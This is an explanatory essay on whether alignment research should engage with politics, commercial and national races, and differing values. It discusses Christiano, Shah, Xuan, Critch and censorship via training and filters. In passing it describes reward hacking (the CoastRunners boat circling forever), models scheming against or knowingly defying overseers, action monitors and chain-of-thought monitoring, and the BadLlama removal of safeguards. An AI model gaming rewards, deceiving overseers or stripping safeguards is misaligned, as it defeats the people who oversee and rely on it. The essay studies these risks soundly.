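# Should alignment research engage with politics, competition and differing values?

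## What the dispute is about

AI alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend, or what is good for people. Most of it is machine-learning research on training methods, tests of how models behave, and tools for examining their internal workings. Researchers disagree about how much they should also consider the circumstances in which their methods will be used. Companies compete to release AI products first, governments treat AI as a source of national power, and people in different cultures want different things from the same system. Some researchers think these are real problems for others to solve, and that a reliable way to make AI do what someone wants is worth having regardless. Others think competition and politics determine whether such a method does any good, or that nobody can define an aligned system without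 first answering a political question.

### One system and its target

InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2022, shows what the technical work looks like. A language model starts out as a program for predicting the next word of a text, which is a different job from helping the person who types. OpenAI's researchers complained that such models produce output that is "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful to the user", and concluded that the models "are not aligned with their users". (The passage appears in Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, which sorts out the rival meanings of the word.)

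The remedy began with people writing examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and the developers used its predictions as a reward to train the language model to give highly ranked answers more often. Ranking is useful because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*, people can judge an answer to a complex language task more easily than they can write a good one.

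Somebody has to choose what the people who rank should reward. Researchers call whatever a system is aligned to its *alignment target*. The target might be a user's instructions, people's preferences, a written set of principles or the outcome of a vote. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) starts from "what a human wants" and immediately notes that this choice is a normative question, meaning one about what ought to be the case.

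It matters if the target developers write down differs even slightly from the one they have in mind. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, retells the story of a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The program learned to score well by driving in circles forever, and it never finished the race.

### The narrow definition and the broad one

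Paul Christiano, who co-wrote early work on training from human feedback, gave the best-known narrow definition. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he wrote that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compared it to a human assistant who buys apples for the boss, believing that the boss likes them, when the boss actually prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because the motive was right, even though the information was wrong. Better information would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. This property is usually called *intent alignment*, a term Christiano used in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) addresses the similar problem of how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions.

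Christiano's definition deliberately covers only getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and excludes figuring out which thing is right. He had earlier used "the alignment problem" for the bigger job of building systems that share human preferences and values. He narrowed the term because he thought the parts he dropped were much less urgent and probably needed quite different techniques. He also called the definition "extremely imprecise", and thought "what H wants", where H is the operator, posed an even bigger difficulty than "trying".

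On the broad definition, an aligned system acts on human values. Gabriel describes the goal this way and splits it into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already written in 2014, as quoted in *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), that a helpful autonomous system must align its values with those of the humans in its environment. He referred to humans in the plural. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and arrives at a definition that includes balancing "the conflicting ethical and political demands" of different groups. The review favoured papers about implementation over papers about governance, so the political part of its definition did not come from a large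 number of policy papers.

A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or post, shows how the two definitions differ. Jha and colleagues describe one that maximises clicks, as its designers want, and in the process leaves its users addicted or polarised. If the designers are the operators, the system is aligned on the narrow definition. Any fault lies in what the company wanted, which is a matter for regulators, customers or the company's conscience rather than for alignment research. On the broad definition the system is misaligned, and fixing it means asking whose values should have counted, which makes politics part of the subject.

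The choice of definition is less decisive than it sounds. Christiano said on AXRP that he could imagine AI going badly for reasons other than alignment, so a person can hold the narrow definition and still think that politics is the bigger danger. The broad definition covers disagreement about values much more readily than it covers competition. A training method that captured everyone's values perfectly would achieve nothing at a company that skipped it to save a month. A definition determines which problems count as alignment. Whether an alignment researcher should worry about the rest is a separate question, and Jha and colleagues warn against this same confusion between a distinction of policy and a distinction of scientific scope.

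They sort the field's aims into three ideals: reliability at the task the developer set, good effects on society, and avoidance of a takeover by AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They argue that progress on one can set back another. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements helps people who worry about misinformation, but it may also make the model more competent, which would worry anyone who fears that a competent model could scheme against its overseers.

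How "alignment" is defined has practical consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, writing about the neighbouring term "AI safety", argue that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, which research trends they take seriously and which of them the public treats as experts. A specialist in voting systems is an outsider to the field if "alignment" means intent alignment, but the field may need more people like her if it means acting on human values.

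### Companies, states and cultures

Three features of the outside world come up again and again in the argument.

One is competition between companies. A *race* here is a contest in which developers or states gain by deploying first and can move faster by cutting safety. Developers usually have to accept some extra cost, delay or lost performance to make a system aligned, and this is called the *alignment tax*. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other researchers, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) gave the example of keeping a human in the loop, which he expected to become really expensive.

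Krueger also argued that partial progress on alignment can increase the danger. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is useless. As alignment improves, the system starts to do valuable work while remaining untrustworthy, and developers become strongly tempted to deploy it. Krueger called this stage the "ditch of danger". A developer who stands to make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody would collect all of the money but bear very little of the risk.

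Many experts share the worry about companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study with 272 participants, a survey in which experts can read one another's comments and revise their answers. One participant wrote that market forces will probably push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". Another thought there were "very easy things" industry could do to make the race less intense. These comments are opinions about what firms will do, not evidence of what they have done.

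Rivalry between states raises the stakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts it into a formula (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do). Each state tries to maximise its security, which the formula defines like this:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The number ψ is greater than zero and measures how much a state minds its rival's strength. If alignment work slows the growth of capability, a state that pauses alone to improve safety falls behind a rival that carries on. Each state therefore cuts safety to the lowest level it can get away with, which is below the level that would be best for the world. The paper calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in which each party does better by defecting, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

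The worry may be reasonable, but the formula doesn't prove it, because the result depends mostly on the assumptions. The formula has no term for the damage from an accident, so by this measure safety has only drawbacks, and a state would cut it even if ψ were zero. If both states race equally hard, they end up worse off by this measure than two cautious states only if ψ is above one, meaning that each minds a gain by its rival more than it values an equal gain of its own. Below that, the loss from racing has to come from the accidents that the formula leaves out. InstructGPT is also an awkward case for the idea that alignment is a disadvantage, since the training that aligned it was also meant to make it more helpful.

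Another part of the dispute is *value pluralism*, which here means that people and cultures hold differing values that cannot all be satisfied at once. Gabriel asks who has the right to decide which principles go into an AI system, and how to prevent some people from simply imposing their views on others. Technical work that tries to make systems reflect or accommodate such differences is called *pluralistic alignment*.

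Christiano's definition describes a single user, which hides the difficulty of aligning AI with many people. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to concentrate on a single human operator. When many people are involved, it is less clear what the AI should be aligned with. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises methods that treat all human feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. It discusses a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", under which users may tune a model to their liking as long as they break no rule of the wider community. That seems sensible, but somebody still has to set the bounds, and communities disagree about where they should be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) would treat preferences as evidence of people's underlying values rather than as the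 target of alignment.

### Four things "engaging" can mean

People who say that alignment research should or shouldn't engage with politics, competition and differing values may have any of four activities in mind. For example, a researcher might find a training method that makes models much more obedient to whoever runs them, and have to decide whether to publish it.

The researcher could think about who will use her method. This requires a *social model*, an explicit account of who will receive a technical result and what they will do with it. She publishes if she expects the first users to be companies that would otherwise ship models they can barely control, but if she expects a secret police force, she may withhold the method or wish she had picked another project.

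She could change the method itself, treating competition and pluralism as technical requirements, like speed or memory use. A technique that doubles the cost of running a model will lose out in a competitive market, so she might spend another year making it cheaper. Or she might make the model obey its user only within rules that the affected communities have agreed to.

She could study the outside forces in their own right, and work out under what conditions competing firms would adopt a method like hers. The formula for rival states is an example of this kind of work.

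Or she could take part in public policy by advising a ministry, testifying to a parliament or signing an open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and over 30,000 people signed it.

A researcher can say yes to one of these questions without saying yes to the others. She might work hard to make the method cheap because she takes competition seriously. She might then publish it for everyone because she doubts that anybody can predict who will use it, and refuse to sign letters for fear that people who dislike them will stop trusting her results. A colleague might treat obedience as a purely technical problem and ignore markets and cultures while working on it, but spend his evenings lobbying for a law on who may operate obedient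 models. Either of them could honestly answer yes or no when asked whether alignment research should engage with politics.

### Who stands where

Christiano and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has defended the narrow definition, keep political questions separate from the technical problem. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked part-time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, objects that an alignment method can help or harm depending on who gets hold of it. Krueger denies that safety is a purely technical problem, and Gabriel treats the choice of values as part of alignment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes much further, extending the task of alignment research to designing decision procedures, oversight structures and "forms of collective control".

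This dispute is largely within the alignment community. A better-known one divides researchers who study AI's present social harms from researchers who fear losing control of future systems. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the stereotypes behind that other dispute, one of which is that alignment people think the problems are technical in nature. Some of them disagree, including the AI researcher Richard Ngo in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025). But Ngo is also wary of political power. His *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* warns that trying to control others will very likely backfire, and his *What just happened?* complains that the wish to stay inside networks of power and money makes researchers less open to new ideas. A reply to him, *pragmatisation the way forward*, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It blames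 the field's failures on political naivety and proposes splitting the field into an intellectual arm, a political arm and a capital arm, so that at least two of them can work with the money and power directly.

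## The case for keeping technical alignment work separate from politics

Most researchers who would keep politics out of technical alignment work agree that politics matters. They argue that the first task is to learn how to make a powerful system do anything we intend, and that technical researchers can work on this before the world agrees on what the system should be for.

### Control before values

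Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, gives the bleakest version of this case in *AGI ruin* (2022), which lists the ways he expects alignment to fail. In the copy on MIRI's website, he writes that ordinary human science could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he expects researchers to get only one critical try at aligning a powerful AI, and to make it with immature tools. He compares these tools to the sigmoid, a function that most neural networks used for decades until the field discovered and adopted a simple alternative called the ReLU.

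If he is right, it doesn't matter whose values a developer hoped to put into the system, because the system won't have them. People on this side sometimes compare arguments about whose values to use with a fight over a poisoned banana. They also worry that asking the question encourages a race, since each rival will want to be the one who answers it.

Others object that a handful of developers shouldn't get so much control over the future. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, agrees in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) that they shouldn't decide how it goes. He would have liked a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since none exists, he expects that whoever builds AGI first will have to take a drastic step to stop anyone from destroying the world with it. He thinks humanity should work out what it wants only after that emergency, taking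 as long as it needs. He doesn't want anyone to lock in present-day morals, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in theirs.

Soares describes the current frontier of alignment research as "can we figure out how to point AGI at anything?" and thinks by far the most likely outcome is that people fail and destroy themselves. If they succeed, he argues, "it shouldn't matter who does the job", because any group that did it correctly would hand the big decisions to some process that lets morality keep developing.

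One commenter called this literally false, arguing that people's values don't all converge on reflection and that there are many ways to extrapolate even one group's values, none of them neutral. Whoever picks the process therefore influences the result, which the commenter thought was fine as long as nobody pretended otherwise. A defender of Soares replied that human brains are very similar and that people tend to converge on large questions such as slavery. Where people still differ, the defender said, the universe has enough room for them to live differently.

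The commenter seems right about neutrality, but Soares's argument doesn't depend on it. His argument does require the people who control the first system to give up their power once the emergency is over. He thinks they probably would, because anyone competent and sane enough to solve alignment is more likely to see why they should, and because all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid imposing their own values. But a company's owners or a defence ministry could control the system by then, and they might not share the researchers' scruples.

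The argument also supports postponing only the choice of values, and it gives no reason to prefer engineering to diplomacy. If alignment research won't finish in time, an obvious remedy is to slow AI development, which takes laws or treaties. In a footnote, Soares himself endorses modest efforts at international coordination.

Not everyone in the field accepts the premise, which Yudkowsky has since put as "we only get one shot at ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Shah quotes and disputes the passage containing that line. He grants that a person can consistently think both that trial and error is extremely valuable and that developers won't get enough of it to solve alignment. He thinks the real disagreement is about how much useful trial and error the current course will provide.

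How much the priority argument proves depends on two things: how likely AI is to escape control, and how bad that would be compared with controlled AI in the wrong hands. A rough calculation makes this clearer. Let *a* be the chance that people can control powerful AI, and *g* the chance that whoever controls it uses it well. Score a good future as 1, loss of control as 0 and controlled AI in bad hands as *b*. The expected value is then:

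V = a × [g + (1 − g) × b]

Suppose first that AI in bad hands is exactly as bad as losing control of it, so *b* is 0 and *V* is just *a* × *g*. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might put *a* at 5%. If *g* is 50%, raising *a* by one percentage point does ten times as much good as raising *g* by one point, which strongly supports the priority argument. But Shah told Asya Bergal in an interview that he saw a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. If *a* is 90%, raising *g* by one point does almost twice as much good as raising *a* by one point.

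The result changes again if misuse is much less bad than losing control. With *b* at 0.5, alignment work comes out ahead even on Shah's number. If *g* stays at 50% and *b* is below −1, meaning a lasting tyranny would be worse than extinction by more than a good future would be better than it, making AI more controllable does harm on average. The formula leaves out how hard each percentage point is to gain, and it treats *a* and *g* as independent, which Soares would dispute. Still, someone with Shah's optimism can't rely heavily on the priority argument, and Shah himself defends the narrow definition with other arguments.

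### Xuan and Shah

Shah set them out in 2021 in reply to Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT who worked on inferring people's motives from their behaviour. Xuan had given a talk at an effective altruism conference and published the transcript online.

Xuan illustrated the problem with an imaginary superintelligent chatbot. A user asks it to make everyone happy, and it proposes putting people in stasis and injecting them with heroin. The user tells it to satisfy people's preferences instead, and it wonders what to do about someone who can't bear to hurt animals but keeps eating meat. The user suggests going by what people would want if they had longer to think. The chatbot predicts that people would then support human extinction to save other species.

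Xuan thought alignment researchers approached such puzzles from a narrow range of philosophical views. They favoured neural networks over systems that reason with symbols, and learning from data over explicit reasoning and planning. They saw people as driven by rewards, equated rationality with maximising expected value, and judged actions by their outcomes. Xuan attributed this partly to the recent success of deep learning and partly to the influence of economics, computer science and effective altruism on the field's founders.

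Other traditions might do better on some problems. Game theorists usually explain social norms as the result of interactions between individuals with preferences. On one reading of Confucian thought, norms instead shape much of what individuals come to value. If that is right, a system that first learns each person's values and then balances them starts in the wrong place. Xuan also argued for pluralism on the political ground that people with different values are more likely to accept AI if its designers have taken their values seriously. The reason Xuan found most compelling was respect for people's freedom to choose their own ideals.

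Shah replied with what he admitted was a caricature of Xuan's view: someone will build a superintelligent system, it will optimise for something, and so researchers must define "the good" correctly before it starts. If that were the problem, he said, the field would indeed be parochial and would benefit from more philosophies.

Shah's own argument began with ordinary tasks that people will give AI, such as suggesting good policies on student debt or investing money without too much risk. As the systems improve, people will give them larger jobs, up to running a whole company. In his view, nobody has a good argument that systems with such broad jobs will follow common sense or stay within bounds, and they might choose plans that work against humans, possibly to the point of extinction. For Shah, alignment is mainly about removing that danger. This requires "a general method for creating AI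 systems that pursue some specific task", with the task understood as people meant it, but does not require defining the good.

Society would then decide what to use the systems for as it usually does, through markets, regulation and public pressure. Shah accepted that humanity might want to be more deliberate about this, and that technical work could help. He pointed to ARCHES, a research agenda by Critch and Krueger, for examples, but wouldn't call that work alignment. He also warned that his might not be the majority view, and that the view he had caricatured was probably more common among alignment researchers.

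Xuan worried less about a single all-powerful optimiser, which Xuan thought people should avoid building, than about structural dangers arising from many AI systems that serve many people. Xuan thought governance might address those dangers better than technical research. Xuan considered technical alignment necessary but not sufficient, which is closer to Shah's position than either might have expected.

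They did disagree about common sense. Xuan suspected that building a machine that follows it is about as hard as defining the good, because common sense includes common *moral* sense and knowledge of how to behave around other people. A personal assistant or a care robot has to make such judgements to do its job.

Shah answered that children learn common sense without any explicit theory of ethics. A sufficiently good imitation of a human would have to include common sense, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 already showed some knowledge of it, though Shah didn't claim that it acted on that knowledge. He was willing to suppose that common sense is normative in the sense that it depends on who is judging, so aliens who had never met humans couldn't build a machine with human common sense. But human behaviour is full of evidence of common sense, so people can build a machine that learns the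 concept from that evidence.

### What "as we meant it" leaves open

Shah's reply is a good answer to the claim that philosophers must finish their job before engineers can start. It is less clear whether it separates engineering from values altogether, partly because of his own example. People who ask for "good policies" on student debt disagree about what would make one good. Some want to forgive the debts, while others think that would be unfair to those who have already paid. A system that does what its user meant will either take the user's side or ask, which is fine if everyone accepts that the user gets to decide.

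DeepMind used to define the problem in a way that avoids this difficulty. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, a job advertisement, describes a failure of intent alignment as a case in which an AI system "knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers". A researcher can test for that without a theory of justice, as long as the designers agree among themselves. The advertisement gave a second team the broader job of making AI do what humans want even when humans find it hard to know what they want, which included removing "subtle biases". People disagree about what counts as a bias, so that team would have had to take a position on at least some contested questions.

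The definition also doesn't cover users who disagree with one another. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* describes a hypothetical household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. No robot can always please all of them. If the grandparent asks it to unlock the front door at night and the parents have told it not to, "the task as we meant it" depends on who "we" refers to.

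Shah could answer that someone tells the robot how to settle such conflicts, perhaps by putting the parents in charge, and the general method ensures that it obeys. Researchers can develop the method without knowing which rule a family will choose, much as a lock manufacturer doesn't need to know who should have the keys. But someone has to choose the rule before the robot can be used in a house, and if the family doesn't, the robot's manufacturer will. So work on the method may be separable from the choice of rule, even though the finished robot isn't. This assumes that one method can implement any rule equally well, which Gabriel denies.

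A more basic doubt is whether alignment is purely an engineering matter even for a single user. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* observes that people discussing alignment often have a sense that it is also a philosophical problem, and perhaps especially an ethical one. When an instruction doesn't cover a case, or its author never imagined the case, the system has to work out how to extend the instruction. Shah's children do this every day, but in situations much like those in which adults taught them. An AI running a company by itself would face more situations for which nobody has yet developed common sense.

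### Room for mistakes

Another commenter asked Shah why, if children learn both common sense and right from wrong, a machine should be trusted to learn only the first. Shah was willing to assume that AI would learn right from wrong about as well as a child does, but he worried about a system that pursues a child's idea of right and wrong as hard as it can. He thought such a system would need a definition that was "very very correct". A system that doesn't push so hard can work from a rougher idea, which is why he called the common-sense approach "much more tolerant of inaccuracies".

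Searching harder for the best plan can make the same error in judgment more dangerous. Suppose a system has a thousand plans that look acceptable, and it judges all of them accurately except one, a disaster that it rates as the best. A system that picks among them at random will choose the disaster about one time in a thousand, but a system that always takes the top-rated plan will choose it every time.

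This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's pessimism or on any view about whose values are best. But the tolerance has limits, because a relaxed system that makes a thousand such choices has about a 63% chance of picking at least one disaster. Shah's approach is safe if people can notice and reverse mistakes, but much less safe if one mistake is fatal or nobody is checking.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes a way to do some of the checking. A monitor examines the actions an AI system proposes, and rejects or flags for further review any that it can't determine to be safe. This doesn't require a definition of a good society, but the monitor does have to detect when it can't judge an action reliably, and people have to accept the delays. A company that wants its AI to act quickly may decide that the monitor flags too much.

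The commenter also asked what "common sense" would restrain. A machine told to use common sense and build the best spaceship it can might recognize that the request was silly, build one normal spaceship and stop. Or it might turn the whole galaxy into spaceships through steps that each looked sensible. Shah wanted the first kind of machine, and said that "common sense" was a placeholder for something more precise that researchers still had to work out. That weakens the argument somewhat, because it is hard to know how well a method tolerates mistakes before anyone can describe it.

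Evidence about language models helps with only part of this. A machine can fail to follow an instruction because it misunderstands, or because it understands and does something else. GPT-3 gave Shah some reason to be optimistic that machines would understand instructions, and that reason has grown stronger as language models have improved. DeepMind's older definition concerns the second kind of failure, since a system that *knowingly* acts against its designers' wishes has understood them.

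### Leaving the rest to others

The remaining argument is about time and skill. An alignment researcher may know how to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, but she probably has no special ability to write competition law, or to judge what Indonesians and Texans want from a chatbot. Other people study those things. If she takes them on herself, she will do them worse, and the problem that few others can work on will wait. (Some who favour this arrangement also fear that political activity would cost researchers the public's trust.)

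Shah made a similar point in 2021 about whether alignment researchers should study many kinds of AI or concentrate on deep learning. He thought a field of a million researchers should definitely diversify and a field of five almost certainly shouldn't, and he considered the field at the time small enough to concentrate. If the same reasoning is applied to politics, whether alignment researchers should engage with it depends on how large the field is, and the reasoning supports leaving political work to others only as long as somebody competent is doing it.

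Shah now leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe it as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, roughly the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. In a job advertisement, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say the team prefers knowledge to advocacy. They write that "Everyone wants AI systems to be safe" and that the difficulties are often factual disagreements or problems of execution.

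They give the example of research on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers can read this reasoning to check what a model is doing, but training a model on it may make the reasoning less trustworthy. The team studied when such training is risky, rather than producing demonstrations of it going wrong. A campaigner might have preferred demonstrations, which are easier to show to a minister, but the study was probably more useful to an engineer deciding whether to train a model that way.

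A reader objected that the team had contributed to a paper on monitoring chain of thought that had no new experiments and seemed to the reader to be pure advocacy. Shah conceded that the distinction isn't clean and said that the team only *prefers* knowledge. He thought it mattered more for decisions inside the company, such as how much time to spend networking to get safety measures into products. He said his team tends to seek "wizard power rather than king power", roughly the power to do things oneself rather than to direct other people.

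This position is milder than the one he defended in 2021. Farquhar and Shah write that it would be bad if everyone focused purely on knowledge. They also list "technical enablers for governance" among the things that set their team apart. A test that a company uses on its own models can be informal, but one that a regulator uses may have to work across companies and be hard to game. The team tries to anticipate such needs with work such as tests for dangerous capabilities and a method for measuring AI progress over several years. Their impression is that most other technical safety researchers don't do this kind of work.

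Someone else at DeepMind, who led some of its technical safety work, had linked the two more closely, calling governance questions "coupled to technical safety" under an earlier advertisement for governance researchers posted by a user called vishal. The plan was to design governance and alignment mechanisms together. That leaves room for specialists, but it rules out engineers finishing a method before handing it to regulators. For instance, if a law requires inspectors to read a model's reasoning, engineers need to know before they build a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

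These advertisements show how researchers at one company divide up their work, but they don't show whether the division makes AI safer. The argument for the division also depends heavily on the claim that everyone wants safe AI. Developers in a race could sincerely want safe AI, agree on every relevant fact and still skip a safety test. Knowing more about the test wouldn't help them much, though an agreement to run it might. Farquhar and Shah offer applicants some influence over such agreements. They write that Google is interested in setting norms and policy on safety, and that because of its reputation for seriousness, its actions generally have more effect on policy than those of other laboratories might.

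## The case that alignment methods help or harm depending on who uses them

Andrew Critch thinks a researcher who finds a better way to control AI can't just hand it over and trust other people to use it well. Farquhar and Shah write that everyone wants safe AI, which would make that trust reasonable. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (Critch, 2024), Critch addresses colleagues who hope to find technical work so clearly good that they needn't worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He tells them that no such field exists, and that alignment research certainly isn't one.

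### Obedience, interpretability and truthfulness

Critch argues that whether a technical idea makes people safer depends on "the human environment in which the idea lands". For example, a model that obeys its user will obey one who wants help building a dangerous AI, perhaps by writing some of the code. Critch says that people once considered this extremely sci-fi but that it had become standard practice by the time he wrote. He makes similar points about interpretability and truthfulness. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can help developers build new models faster, which may intensify a race. A truthful model will give true answers to someone who asks how to build an unsafe AGI.

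In all these examples, a well-behaved system helps someone build a badly behaved one. A reader suggested a more direct example, in which a dictator could use corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets the people in charge correct it, to enforce his rule. The AI would stay under the dictator's control throughout, and the harm would come from him.

Critch also claims that alignment advances "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning that they bring forward the arrival of very powerful AI. He argues that companies adopt new ways of making AI do what they want almost immediately, because customers want products that follow instructions and the companies' own programmers want internal tools that do the same. InstructGPT fits this pattern, but Critch doesn't count cases. He bases "almost always" on his own observation of the field over about fifteen years.

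He doesn't think faster is always worse. He was happy with how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4, because it helped the public understand what was happening. Delay can also be dangerous. If hardware keeps accumulating while AI software lags behind, a later software breakthrough could suddenly have an enormous amount of hardware to run on.

Critch therefore rejects sorting research into good "safety" work and bad "capabilities" work. He wants technical staff to form explicit social models instead, though he admits he has no trick for doing this. He also warns that people who build large alliances have a motive to blur words like "safety", "security" and "alignment", since more people will join if each can read their own concern into the word.

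### What his readers said

One reader agreed that an AI that does what its user wants could still destroy the world, but would call that successful alignment with a bad outcome. This is correct on Christiano's narrow definition, though it doesn't make anyone safer. The reader's more important point was that someone who thinks humanity is much more likely to lose control of AI than to suffer under the people who control it should expect more obedience to help on balance, even if it brings powerful AI sooner. Such a person can work on obedience without worrying much about how others will apply it.

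That doesn't refute Critch's literal claim, because work that helps in expectation is not *certain* to help. But few researchers ask for certainty. An angrier reader called Critch's target a straw man, saying that most researchers believe only that their work is likely to help in the current environment. The same reader thought interpretability might at least steer developers towards more transparent models, even if it also sped up their work.

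I think both readers are largely right, but anyone who judges that their work will help "in the current environment" already has a social model that they have not written down or checked.

Other readers hoped to avoid the problem by choosing a better alignment target. One suggested aligning AI to human flourishing instead of the user's wishes. Critch agreed that he most wants AI to serve flourishing, but said that without a social model, nobody can adequately check whether a piece of technical research will promote it. Another reader imagined an AI that studies human values for itself and aims at whatever it finds. If human values are a matter of fact, fixed mostly by evolution, such an AI might arrive at the same target regardless of who switched it on. The reader called these assumptions strong and specific. Even if they hold, the AI's owner would have to let it act on findings the owner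 dislikes.

The hardest objection for Critch is that people don't have good social models of almost any technology, even in retrospect. If historians can't agree on what a past invention did to society, an engineer is unlikely to predict what next year's training method will do. But researchers can often see that a method's effects depend on who uses it without forecasting its effects on society. One reader praised demonstrations like "BadLlama", which targeted the safeguards on the Llama language model, because they make people take safety seriously. Someone replied that such work does good because the researchers publish it, and that the same findings could help a shady company bypass the safeguards.

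### When a better method leaves the danger unchanged

Some invented numbers show how much can depend on the user. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people lose control of powerful AI. If they keep control, there is a 10% chance that somebody uses it for catastrophic abuse, such as setting up a permanent dictatorship. The total risk is:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28, or 28%

Now suppose an alignment advance halves the risk of losing control:

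0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19, or 19%

This looks like a large improvement. But if the same advance makes AI so obedient that it doubles the risk of abuse, the total goes back to where it started:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28, or 28%

More generally, let *u* be the initial risk of losing control and *m* the initial risk of abuse if people keep control. An advance that halves *u* and doubles *m* changes the total risk by *m* − *u*/2, so it lowers the total only if *m* is less than half of *u*. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, with *u* at 95%, should welcome the advance if *m* is below 47.5%, while someone with Shah's old estimate of 10% should welcome it only if *m* is below 5%. So the reader who defended obedience and the readers who worried about dictators could both be reasoning correctly from different estimates.

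The result can be worse when we account for Critch's point about speed. If the advance also makes powerful AI arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare, the risk of losing control might fall only to 15%. With the risk of abuse doubled, the total risk would then be 32%, higher than if nobody had made the advance.

Nobody has measured whether any real alignment method changes the risk of abuse, let alone doubles it. The calculation also treats the two disasters as equally bad, which many people would dispute. Researchers can, however, check whether powerful people already use alignment methods for purposes that the methods' inventors would hate.

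### Three places to censor a model

Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that whether alignment methods help or harm depends on who uses them. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), their position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes these methods as dual use, meaning that they serve both protective and harmful purposes. For example, the training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

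Ball and Hackemann worry about censorship, which keeps information from users, and about manipulation, which gives users distorted facts or slanted answers. Every alignment method changes what a model says, and societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, so they need a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

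A developer can control a model's output by choosing its training data, by training it further afterwards, or by adding controls while it runs. Ball and Hackemann rate how hard each method is to use and how deeply it changes the model:

| | Filtering the training data | Further training | Controls while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
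| Expertise needed | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of making changes | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of the change | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

Developers normally filter training data to remove duplicates, personal details and unsafe or adult material, which they sometimes detect just by counting dirty words. A censor can use the same filters to remove mentions of an event or a point of view. A model that has never read about an event can't describe it unless someone supplies the information later. According to a 2024 article in the *Financial Times*, which the paper cites, Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of keywords that violate "core socialist values". *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider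 safe for training.

Censored text also affects models whose developers never meant to censor anything. Some Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's heavy influence on the available text. This is worrying, but it is a weak example of misused alignment research, because the censorship came from the training data and the developers didn't have to use alignment methods to produce it.

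Further training provides better evidence. A developer that uses human rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, can slant the model by choosing who does the ranking and what to tell them. Developers can also train the model to follow written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. That makes the target easier to change, since rewriting principles takes less work than collecting new rankings.

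China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. An American or European developer might use a similar set of prompts to check that a model refuses to help with weapons. In May 2024 the regulator also revealed plans for a chatbot trained partly on the 14-point political philosophy of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

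Controls at run time are the cheapest. One is the system prompt, instructions that the developer puts before every conversation and that users don't normally see. Another is a separate program that checks answers and blocks some of them. Journalists from the *Financial Times* saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

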